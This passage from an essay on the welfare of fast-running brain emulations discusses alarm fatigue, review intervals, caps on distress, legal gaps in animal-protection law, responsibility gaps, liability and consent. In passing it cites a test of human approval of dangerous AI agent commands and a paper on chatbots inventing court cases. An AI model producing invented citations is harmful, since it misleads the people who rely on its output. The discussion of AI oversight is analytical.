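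Some of the delay in responding to alarms may reflect good judgement. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, found a mean response time of more than ten minutes, but fewer than 1% of the alarms were actionable. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses reached the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average. In three Swedish emergency departments, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff confirmed severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and minor ones in 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than a second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for minor ones. But true alarms could not be identified in the study, and staff can confirm an alarm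 quickly without judging it correctly.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review of 13 studies by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), describes patients who died after staff switched off monitors or failed to respond to them.

Slow responses do little harm to a halted emulation. The danger is that a reviewer will press "resume" without looking, which hospital response times don't measure. Claude Code, an AI programming tool that can ask its user to approve each command before it runs, offers a better comparison. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers in which each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

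Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with software, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A reviewer whose whole job is to protect an emulation should do much better than 13.6%. The decline with repetition is more likely to apply to such a reviewer. At k = 1,000 with one false alarm per 10 emulated hours, a reviewer would handle about 45 halts in an eight-hour day, nearly all of them false.

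The formula also gives laboratories an incentive to rush reviews. Cutting each review from ten minutes to one raises the maximum speed tenfold, and any resulting harm to the emulations would not appear in the laboratory's accounts. One safeguard is to mix in saved recordings of earlier episodes that reviewers had agreed were distress, and to count how often reviewers choose to resume the emulation. Because the test uses existing recordings, no emulation has to suffer again for it.

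### Ways to raise the ceiling

Halving the number of false alarms doubles the ceiling on speed. A higher threshold would achieve this, but the marker would then miss more distress. A threshold that changes with the emulation's state might miss less. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* examined 2,876 alarms from 65 children and found that 30% of the false ones came between six and nine in the morning, which suggests that waking up triggers false alarms. A laboratory could likewise raise the threshold while an emulated mouse runs hard, though a mouse running from something frightening would then have less protection.

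Hiring more reviewers helps a single run only if they cover the night or divide up the recording. It helps more when there are many runs, because one person can support at most 600 emulated hours per clock hour across all of them, assuming one alarm per 100 emulated hours and ten minutes per review. At that rate, the developers of Emma, in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, would need about 37,000 full-time reviewers for her 10 million subjective years. For comparison, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* puts the response to alarms at 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time.

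A laboratory could instead review a random tenth of the halts and resume the rest automatically. In the example with an effective speed of 375, this raises the speed to 857. A real alarm would have a 90% chance of going unread, and the emulation would restart in the same pain, though the marker should soon go off again. If detection takes 19 emulated seconds, as with the stricter CUSUM rule, the emulation would spend about three minutes in distress, on average, before a person reviewed the halt. Sending every second halt for the same reason to a reviewer would shorten that time. Sampling works badly for pains that come and go, since each episode may look like a new false alarm.

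Alternatively, an emulation could resume automatically after a minor alarm. Many hospital alarms stop by themselves. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. In *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) found that clinicians ignored 41% of alarms. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a commentary on that study, reports that waiting 19 seconds before sounding an alarm would have removed 67% of the ineffective and ignored alarms.

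An emulation's state doesn't change while it is paused, so the simulator would have to run it for a trial period, say 20 emulated seconds, and call a reviewer only if the marker stayed on. If this cleared two-thirds of the false alarms, the effective speed would rise from 375 to about 640 times real time. When the alarm is real, though, the trial would add up to 20 seconds of distress. Trial time has to count toward the caps, so a ten-second episode cap would rule out a trial that long.

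### Fast software as the reviewer

Software can shorten the review. If a program takes one second per alarm, the speed ceiling at one alarm per 100 emulated hours rises to 360,000, and a run at k = 1,000 loses almost no speed. In Anthropic's test, the software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

That result doesn't transfer easily to distress. People broadly agree on which commands are dangerous, so engineers can check the software's answers, but nobody has brain recordings labeled with the true amount of suffering. If the program relies on the same signals as the marker, it will probably repeat the marker's mistakes. Sandberg's paper also cautions that fast decisions may rest on little data, which would be true of a program that judged an emulation's mood from a second of activity.

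Software could gather more evidence before deciding. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* (Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested a device that responded to a suspected seizure by giving the patient a simple sum and a memory task on a phone. These tests cancelled all the false alarms in the patients who used them. The phone did not give the tests at night, or to young children or people with intellectual disabilities. An emulated person could answer a few questions in a fraction of a second of clock time, but would have to run, perhaps in pain, to do so. An emulated mouse would need some other test, such as whether it still goes to a favourite food.

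The safest use of such a program is to clear obvious false alarms and leave the rest to people. If it cleared 95% of false alarms, reviewers would see one per 2,000 emulated hours, and the run could average about 920 times real time. If it also wrongly cleared 11% of real alarms, the rate at which Anthropic's software missed dangerous commands, the run would restart automatically after those alarms. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

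The reviewer could be a human emulation running as fast as its subject. At k = 1,000, a ten-minute review would take 0.6 seconds of real time. But this reviewer could become bored, lonely or careless after many alarms, and would need its own caps, triggers and reviewer.

### Running slowly until the markers are tested

A laboratory could vary an emulation's speed, running it at human speed in new or risky conditions, with people watching, and faster only in conditions where the markers have already worked well. New conditions would include a new drug, a new virtual environment or a longer period alone.

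Even a small share of emulated time at human speed takes up most of the clock time. If an emulation spends 10% of its emulated time at human speed (k = 1) and the rest at an effective speed of 375, its overall speed is about 10. With 1% at human speed, it is about 79. A laboratory will therefore be tempted to declare too early that conditions have been tested, so someone outside the project should decide when they have been.

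The stricter policy is to run everything in real time until researchers have validated the markers. An unwatched night then lasts sixteen hours for the emulation instead of nearly two years, and staff can compare the marker with the animal's behaviour as they would for a live mouse. For brief pains, the testing needn't take long or cause much suffering. If a marker detects 60 out of 60 episodes that observers agree are painful, researchers can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of episodes like those. Sixty heat tests of four seconds each would cause four minutes of pain in total.

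Following an emulated mouse through a two-year life takes two years at human speed but less than two days at an effective speed of 375, so the policy would delay treatments that depend on such studies. Slowing the run also doesn't reduce the emulated time that an animal spends in pain during a planned experiment, and it increases the suffering if suffering is measured in clock time.

Running at human speed would still lose less research than the speed ratio suggests. If the monitor raises one false alarm every 3.3 subjective hours, the median for the EEG programs, and each review takes ten minutes, a run at k = 1,000 averages only about 20 times real time. Human speed would therefore slow the work about twentyfold. A run at k = 100 would average nearly 17 times real time, and any delay in the monitor would let through only a tenth as much distress. While the markers produce this many false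 alarms, there is little reason to run at k = 1,000.

It seems best to start a new kind of emulation at human speed, then raise the speed in each condition as researchers confirm that the markers work there. This limit would not yet slow the most detailed mammalian models, which already run slower than real time. Later, it would delay research on some questions far more than others. Researchers could test a marker for brief pain on many copies at once and finish within days, but learning what a year of isolation does to an emulated mouse would take a year at human speed, however many copies they ran.

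## Who answers for harm between reviews

British law identifies people who have to answer for a laboratory mouse that suffers unseen overnight, but no law does so for an emulated mouse. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is fair to blame anyone for what happens inside a machine that runs too fast to supervise.

### Who answers for a laboratory animal

In Britain, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* governs animal experiments. *Use of animals in bioscience research*, a guide from UKRI, the country's main public research funder, explains that each experiment needs Home Office licences for the establishment, the project and each person who carries out procedures. The personal licence holder has primary responsibility for looking after the animals. The project licence holder must keep the work within its approved limits on severity, and the establishment licence holder is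 responsible for the premises, the staff and the standard of care.

The establishment must also name a veterinary surgeon and a welfare officer, who oversees the animals' daily care. If either is worried about an animal's condition, they should tell the personal licence holder. If they can't reach the licence holder, they should have the animal treated or killed.

The European Union directive works in much the same way. Each establishment needs a designated veterinarian, an animal-welfare body and someone on site who is responsible for the animals' welfare. Each project also has named people responsible for it, and member states set the penalties.

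American law relies more on committees. Each research institution appoints one to approve experiments and suspend work that breaks the rules, and an attending veterinarian oversees the animals' care. The committee must inspect the animal facilities at least every six months, which is 500 emulated years at k = 1,000.

### Why software falls outside these rules

Section 1 of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects living vertebrates other than humans, and living cephalopods such as octopuses. It defines a vertebrate as an animal of the subphylum Vertebrata. An emulated mouse is a program, so it doesn't qualify, even if it feels pain.

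Under the Act, an animal counts as alive until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. If a laboratory makes an emulation by slicing and scanning a mouse's brain, the mouse loses its protection at the latest when the slicing destroys its brain. The laboratory can run the emulation for a thousand years without a licence, though it may need one to obtain the brain.

The European directive has the same gap, since it covers only live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods. It does take some account of delayed suffering. It protects animals otherwise too immature to qualify if the laboratory will let them grow up and the experiment is likely to make them suffer later, but this protection also applies only to live animals.

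In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act covers certain warm-blooded animals, and a separate policy attached to federal health funding covers live vertebrates, including laboratory mice. Neither definition includes programs. American rules on human research wouldn't cover a human emulation either, because they protect living individuals. If the donor is still alive, the rules might protect the donor's privacy but not the emulation.

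Legislators have widened these laws before. Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus* describes how Britain protected the common octopus in 1993, after considering evidence that it might feel pain, and all other cephalopods in 2013. A European Parliament summary gives similar evidence as the reason the directive covers cephalopods. British ministers can add other invertebrates by order, without a new Act. They can't add emulations that way, because the Act defines an invertebrate as a kind of animal, so Parliament would have to change the law.

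Until it does, a laboratory can run an emulated mouse without a licence, a welfare officer or a vet. The emulation is the laboratory's property. If a hacker stole a copy and tortured it, the law would treat the laboratory as the victim.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Someone may be morally responsible for harm even if no law applies. But Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody is responsible for the harm some machines cause. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. An operator can control an ordinary machine because its manual describes what it will do, but a machine that learns may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.

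One of his examples is a group of lifts that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lifts learn by trial and error, so the manufacturer can't remove the errors without removing the learning.

Matthias adds that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast for them to control in real time. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician or anyone else, and society would share the cost through taxes or insurance.

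### One night at a thousand times real time

Suppose a laboratory runs an emulated mouse at k = 1,000, with a one-hour cap on total distress but no cap on the length of the run. In March, false alarms keep stopping the run, so an engineer raises the marker's threshold with the project leader's approval. At one o'clock one morning in April, the mouse develops a steady pain in its gut. The pain stays just below the new threshold, so the counter doesn't move, and the technician watching the screen all night sees a calm mouse. The mouse passes its one-hour limit after 3.6 seconds of real time. By the nine o'clock review, it has been in pain for 8,000 emulated hours, or about eleven months.

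On Matthias's account, there may be a responsibility gap here. The engineer didn't know this pain was coming, and the technician had neither the information nor the time to stop it. But the comparison with Mars fails because the laboratory chose k, whereas nobody chose the distance to Mars. It also fails because society can't share the harm from this accident, which the mouse has already suffered.

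Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. Some harms are accidents, for which blame would be inappropriate. In other cases the blame is indirect, as when a drunk person cannot avoid causing harm but could have prevented it by staying sober. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, write that designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators may deserve indirect blame.

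The engineer was able to think clearly in March, when she chose the new threshold. If she tested it on recordings of many kinds of pain and it missed almost none, the April night may have been an accident on her part. If she only checked that the false alarms stopped, she is to blame for what the marker missed. The project leader has less of an excuse, because a cap on run length would have limited the harm even if the marker failed completely.

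Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the practical problem is a lack of control, which people have a duty to correct until the risk is acceptable. They suggest giving the machine moral agency, keeping meaningful human control, engineering for safety, or using social control. Moral agency would not help the emulated mouse, which is the victim. The emulation runs too fast for people to control it during the run. The remaining options are safety engineering, such as caps on subjective time and automatic pauses, and outside rules that make laboratories use them.

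Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that many people are responsible at once, so there is no responsibility gap. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with him, and he owes the parents an explanation. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right and their contribution was small.

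The engineer, the project leader and whoever set the review time would all owe an explanation for the April night. Kiener's view works less well for the mouse, because someone has to be entitled to ask for that explanation. The child in his example has parents who can ask, but the mouse has nobody unless the laboratory or the law appoints someone.

The technician is the person most likely to be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, which protects the system and the people who designed it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves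 closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators misread the instruments they had and shut off the remaining pumps.

Newspapers blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but the managers had ignored the faulty pipe for weeks, and the designers had left out a direct reading of the water level. The emulation's technician did even less wrong than those operators, but an inquiry that begins with who was on duty would probably still examine him first.

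### Responsibility for the numbers

Before the technician arrived, other people had chosen the numbers that determined how long the mouse could suffer unseen. They could also have estimated how much unseen suffering to expect.

Suppose faults that the marker misses begin at an average rate of λ per emulated hour, and each lasts until the next review. If the time between reviews is U emulated hours, the chance of a fault in that time is about λ × U, and a fault lasts U/2 on average. As long as faults are rare,

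expected unseen distress = λ × U² / 2

Since U is k × T, doubling the speed doubles both the chance of a fault in a given night and how long the fault lasts in emulated time, so the expected distress quadruples. The table assumes a sixteen-hour night and an illustrative rate of one missed fault per 100 emulated years.

| Settings for the night | Emulated time covered | Expected unseen distress |
|---|---|---|
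| k = 1,000, one review in the morning | 667 days | 146 hours |
| k = 500, one review in the morning | 333 days | 37 hours |
| k = 1,000, a review every two hours | 667 days | 18 hours |
| k = 1,000, run pauses after 30 emulated days | 30 days | 18 minutes |

A laboratory won't know λ exactly, especially at first, but it can still read off the worst case, which doesn't require knowing λ. For the first row, the worst case is 667 days.

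Matthias thinks statistics are of little use in assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. That is a fair reply to someone asking why a particular mouse fell ill on a particular night. But the person who sets an emulation's speed or review interval is choosing between rates of harm, and can reasonably answer for the rate they choose.

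Two recent papers on AI and the law support treating such harm as foreseeable. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) discusses chatbots that invent court cases, and argues that a failure is an engineering risk rather than an unforeseeable accident if it can be calculated from a system's design and input. The lawyer who signs the document remains responsible for it. By the same reasoning, whoever signs the plan for an overnight run should answer for the harm the plan's own figures predict.

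*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests using a system's own risk estimates as evidence in a test for negligence called the Hand formula. The formula comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. It counts people as careless if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. In the table, checking every two hours prevents about 128 hours of expected distress. If a night reviewer costs $400, the laboratory is careless by this test if an hour of the mouse's distress counts for more than about $3. No court has set such a price, and at present the mouse's pain isn't a loss that anyone could claim for. The calculation is still useful to a laboratory, because it shows what price the laboratory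 is implicitly putting on the pain.

Experts already place most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose median responsibility ratings for developers of general-purpose models were 4 to 5 out of 5 for nearly all of 24 risks. One respondent reasoned that developers decide critical parameters such as default settings. The results are less helpful on suffering in machines, because respondents disagreed about whether "AI welfare risks" meant harm to AI systems or to humans.

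Responsibility can be hard to assign because different people choose the numbers. The engineer can say that her threshold would have been safe with a cap on run length, and the director can say that a morning review would have been enough at a lower speed, and they may both be right. A laboratory could address this by having one senior person sign for the combined result, which in this case is up to 667 subjective days of possible unseen distress per night.

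That person may say that rivals run at k = 1,000 too. Bradley and Saad consider the same excuse from OpenMind, the company in their thought experiment, which might claim that if it treated its emulation well, it would only lose the market to less ethical companies. They reply that the excuse is self-fulfilling, because if every company accepts it, the companies create the race that each of them feared.

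### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Financial regulators already penalise firms for poor controls on fast automated systems, as the SEC did with the American broker Knight Capital in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In 2003 Knight stopped using a piece of trading code but left it on its servers. The code counted the shares it had traded so it would stop when it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test the old code again. Seven years later, a technician installed new software but missed one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

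When the market opened on 1 August 2012, a signal meant for the new software activated the old code on the eighth server. The old code kept sending orders because it had no working counter. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. An emulation running at k = 1,000 would experience about 31 days in those 45 minutes.

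Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The main monitoring program relied on a person to watch it and didn't display the limits. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old code there too.

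The SEC charged Knight, not the technician, with breaking a 2010 rule on market access. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits, to review those controls regularly, and to have the chief executive certify them every year. Knight had been breaking the rule for more than a year before the morning of the loss, so it would have been in violation even if it had lost nothing.

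An emulation laboratory could work under a similar rule. The laboratory would have to connect its caps to a mechanism that stops the run, test its counters after every software change, and have its director certify the settings. An inspector could then find a violation before any emulation suffered. Staff would also need instructions to halt a faulty run before looking for the cause.

Knight's example is less encouraging about incentives. The firm had hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money at risk and still left the limit unconnected. Its penalty was less than 3% of what it lost in the accident. A laboratory whose emulation suffers for a month loses only some data and computer time, so nearly all of its financial incentive to prevent the suffering would have to come from the penalty.

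### Strict liability, funders and hardware providers

It can be hard to prove who chose a number and whether the choice was careless. Strict liability avoids both questions by making the institution pay for harm regardless of fault. Kiener explains that proof of due care can save someone from blame but makes no difference under strict liability, so the laboratory would have to pay even if the engineer had tested her threshold thoroughly. This would give the laboratory a reason to run fewer or slower emulations, as well as to run them carefully.

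Someone has to discover the harm, and the laboratory controls the marker. A laboratory that has to pay for each hour of distress it detects has a reason to build a marker that detects very little. A regulator could instead charge for unreviewed time, which the step counter records whether or not the marker works. A sixteen-hour night would then cost a thousand times as much at k = 1,000 as at real time. The charge would also apply to runs in which the emulation was content, and a rich company might treat it as an ordinary expense. It would work best alongside personal responsibility for the settings, since if only the institution is fined, the same people might be free to choose the same settings again.

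Funders can act earlier than courts. UKRI already requires researchers who use its biology council's money for animal work to comply with the British Act. A funder could ask applicants for the speed, caps, thresholds and review interval of each planned run, and refuse to fund a plan if, in the worst case, harm could last too long. But this wouldn't affect a company that pays for its own research.

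A duty on whoever supplies the computers would reach companies too. But the supplier may not know that a program is an emulation, and finding out could mean searching through an emulated person's thoughts. A narrower duty seems more reasonable, such as providing an emergency stop and a run-length cap that the customer can't secretly disable, and keeping a record of the settings.

Kiener's view may hold suppliers responsible for too little. In one of his examples, a driver's settings make a car crash, and a faulty backup system would have caused the crash anyway. Only the driver has to answer for it, because the backup played no part in the crash. By similar reasoning, a supplier with a broken emergency stop would have nothing to answer for if nobody pressed it. Regulators should therefore require suppliers to test the stop regularly.

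### What a donor can agree to

A human donor, unlike a mouse, can agree to a brain scan. Whether the donor can also agree to what happens to the emulation depends partly on whether the emulation is the same person. If it is, the agreement resembles a decision about one's own future medical care. But if the donor is still alive after the scan, there are two people, and the donor has agreed to something on the other's behalf. Even parents can't normally volunteer a child for painful research that won't help the child.

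Bradley and Saad give several reasons to doubt that OpenMind could rely on its emulation's consent. She can't consent in advance to the process that creates her, or give informed consent while the company deceives her to test her behaviour. And because the treatment harms her and mainly benefits others, the evidence of consent should be stronger than usual, as it is when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

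A donor's consent avoids only the first problem, because the donor exists before the scan. The donor still cannot know what it is like to live as an emulation, and the research will mostly benefit other people.

Bradley and Saad also point out that consent at one stage does not guarantee consent later, because the emulation's mind changes. High speed makes this problem much worse. A month after the scan, an emulation that has run continuously at k = 1,000 has lived 82 subjective years since the donor consented.

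It would be safer to let donors add protections but not remove them. Similarly, English law lets adults refuse a future medical treatment in advance but not demand one. A donor might forbid experiments on pain, require a pause after 30 emulated days without company, or name the people who may restart a paused run. The simulator could enforce the time limits automatically.

Once the emulation is running and can decide for itself, its own wishes should replace the donor's. A cautious donor might ask for the run to end at the first sign of distress, while the emulation might put up with a bad week to finish a book. The laboratory could ask it to confirm or change the instructions once every emulated year, or about every nine hours in real time at k = 1,000.

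The laboratory shouldn't alter the emulation to make it agree. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft designed to dive joyfully into the sun. They doubt that designing a machine this way is acceptable, even though it has its values from the start, and think it should at least have a chance to reflect on and change them. An emulation would start with its donor's values, so the laboratory would have to overwrite them to get agreement this way.

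### Who speaks for an emulation

A living donor would have trouble speaking for a human emulation in distress, even though they may seem the obvious person to do it. They can't follow a life that moves a thousand times faster, and they may have been paid for the scan or be hoping for the results. A pause gives the donor time to catch up but doesn't remove any conflict of interest.

Bradley and Saad consider having the company appoint an AI welfare officer to monitor and defend the emulation's interests. They think this may be necessary but is far from enough, because the company can't ensure that anyone represents the emulation in the places where customers use it, or in politics and the courts.

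Such an officer could do more within a single laboratory, especially if an outside body appointed them. The officer could see the settings before a run, read the logs afterwards and keep a run paused against the laboratory's wishes. The officer would also have standing to demand the explanations that Kiener thinks people owe. Suing for damages would be harder, because a court would first have to accept that an emulation can be a party to a case.

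### What compensation could mean

After Knight's accident, money could have compensated anyone who had traded at a bad price. An emulation that owns nothing has little use for money unless someone holds it in trust. The emulation might prefer more running time, better surroundings, the company of other emulations or a guarantee of safe storage.

The high speed that makes the harm possible also makes it easy to compensate an emulation with good time. If a mouse emulation lost eleven months to pain, the laboratory could give it eleven good months in eight hours of computer time. Having to do so would hardly deter anyone.

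Bradley and Saad doubt that later pleasure can make up for what an emulation has been through. They cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once helped her get a large pay rise. Even if you later give her something she considers enough to make up for the punch, you have still wronged her. Likewise, a few happy years in a virtual world wouldn't cancel the wrong of making an emulation suffer. Bradley and Saad also expect that most companies wouldn't bother to compensate emulations, just as most shoppers choose cheap meat over meat from animals that had a good life.

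Paying emulations for their work raises similar problems. OpenMind could put the market wage into an account for its emulation, but she would have had no chance to look for another job and no easy way to spend the money. Bradley and Saad compare this with paying slaves or prisoners, which is better than not paying them but doesn't make their situation fair.

Compensation also has to reach the one who suffered. Bradley and Saad argue that pleasure given to later copies can't make up for what earlier ones went through. If a laboratory deletes a copy that spent eleven months in pain and treats a fresh one generously, it hasn't compensated the copy that suffered. The case is harder if the laboratory rolls the same emulation back to the evening before the pain began, because the restored emulation may be the same individual. But it has no memory of the pain and may not understand what the compensation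 is for.

A laboratory should therefore keep the emulation that suffered, relieve its pain before running it again, and, if it is a person, tell it what happened and ask what it wants. Any fine should be separate from these duties and large enough to matter to the laboratory. Part of the fine could be set aside to pay for the emulation's storage and care if the laboratory closes before the emulation recovers.
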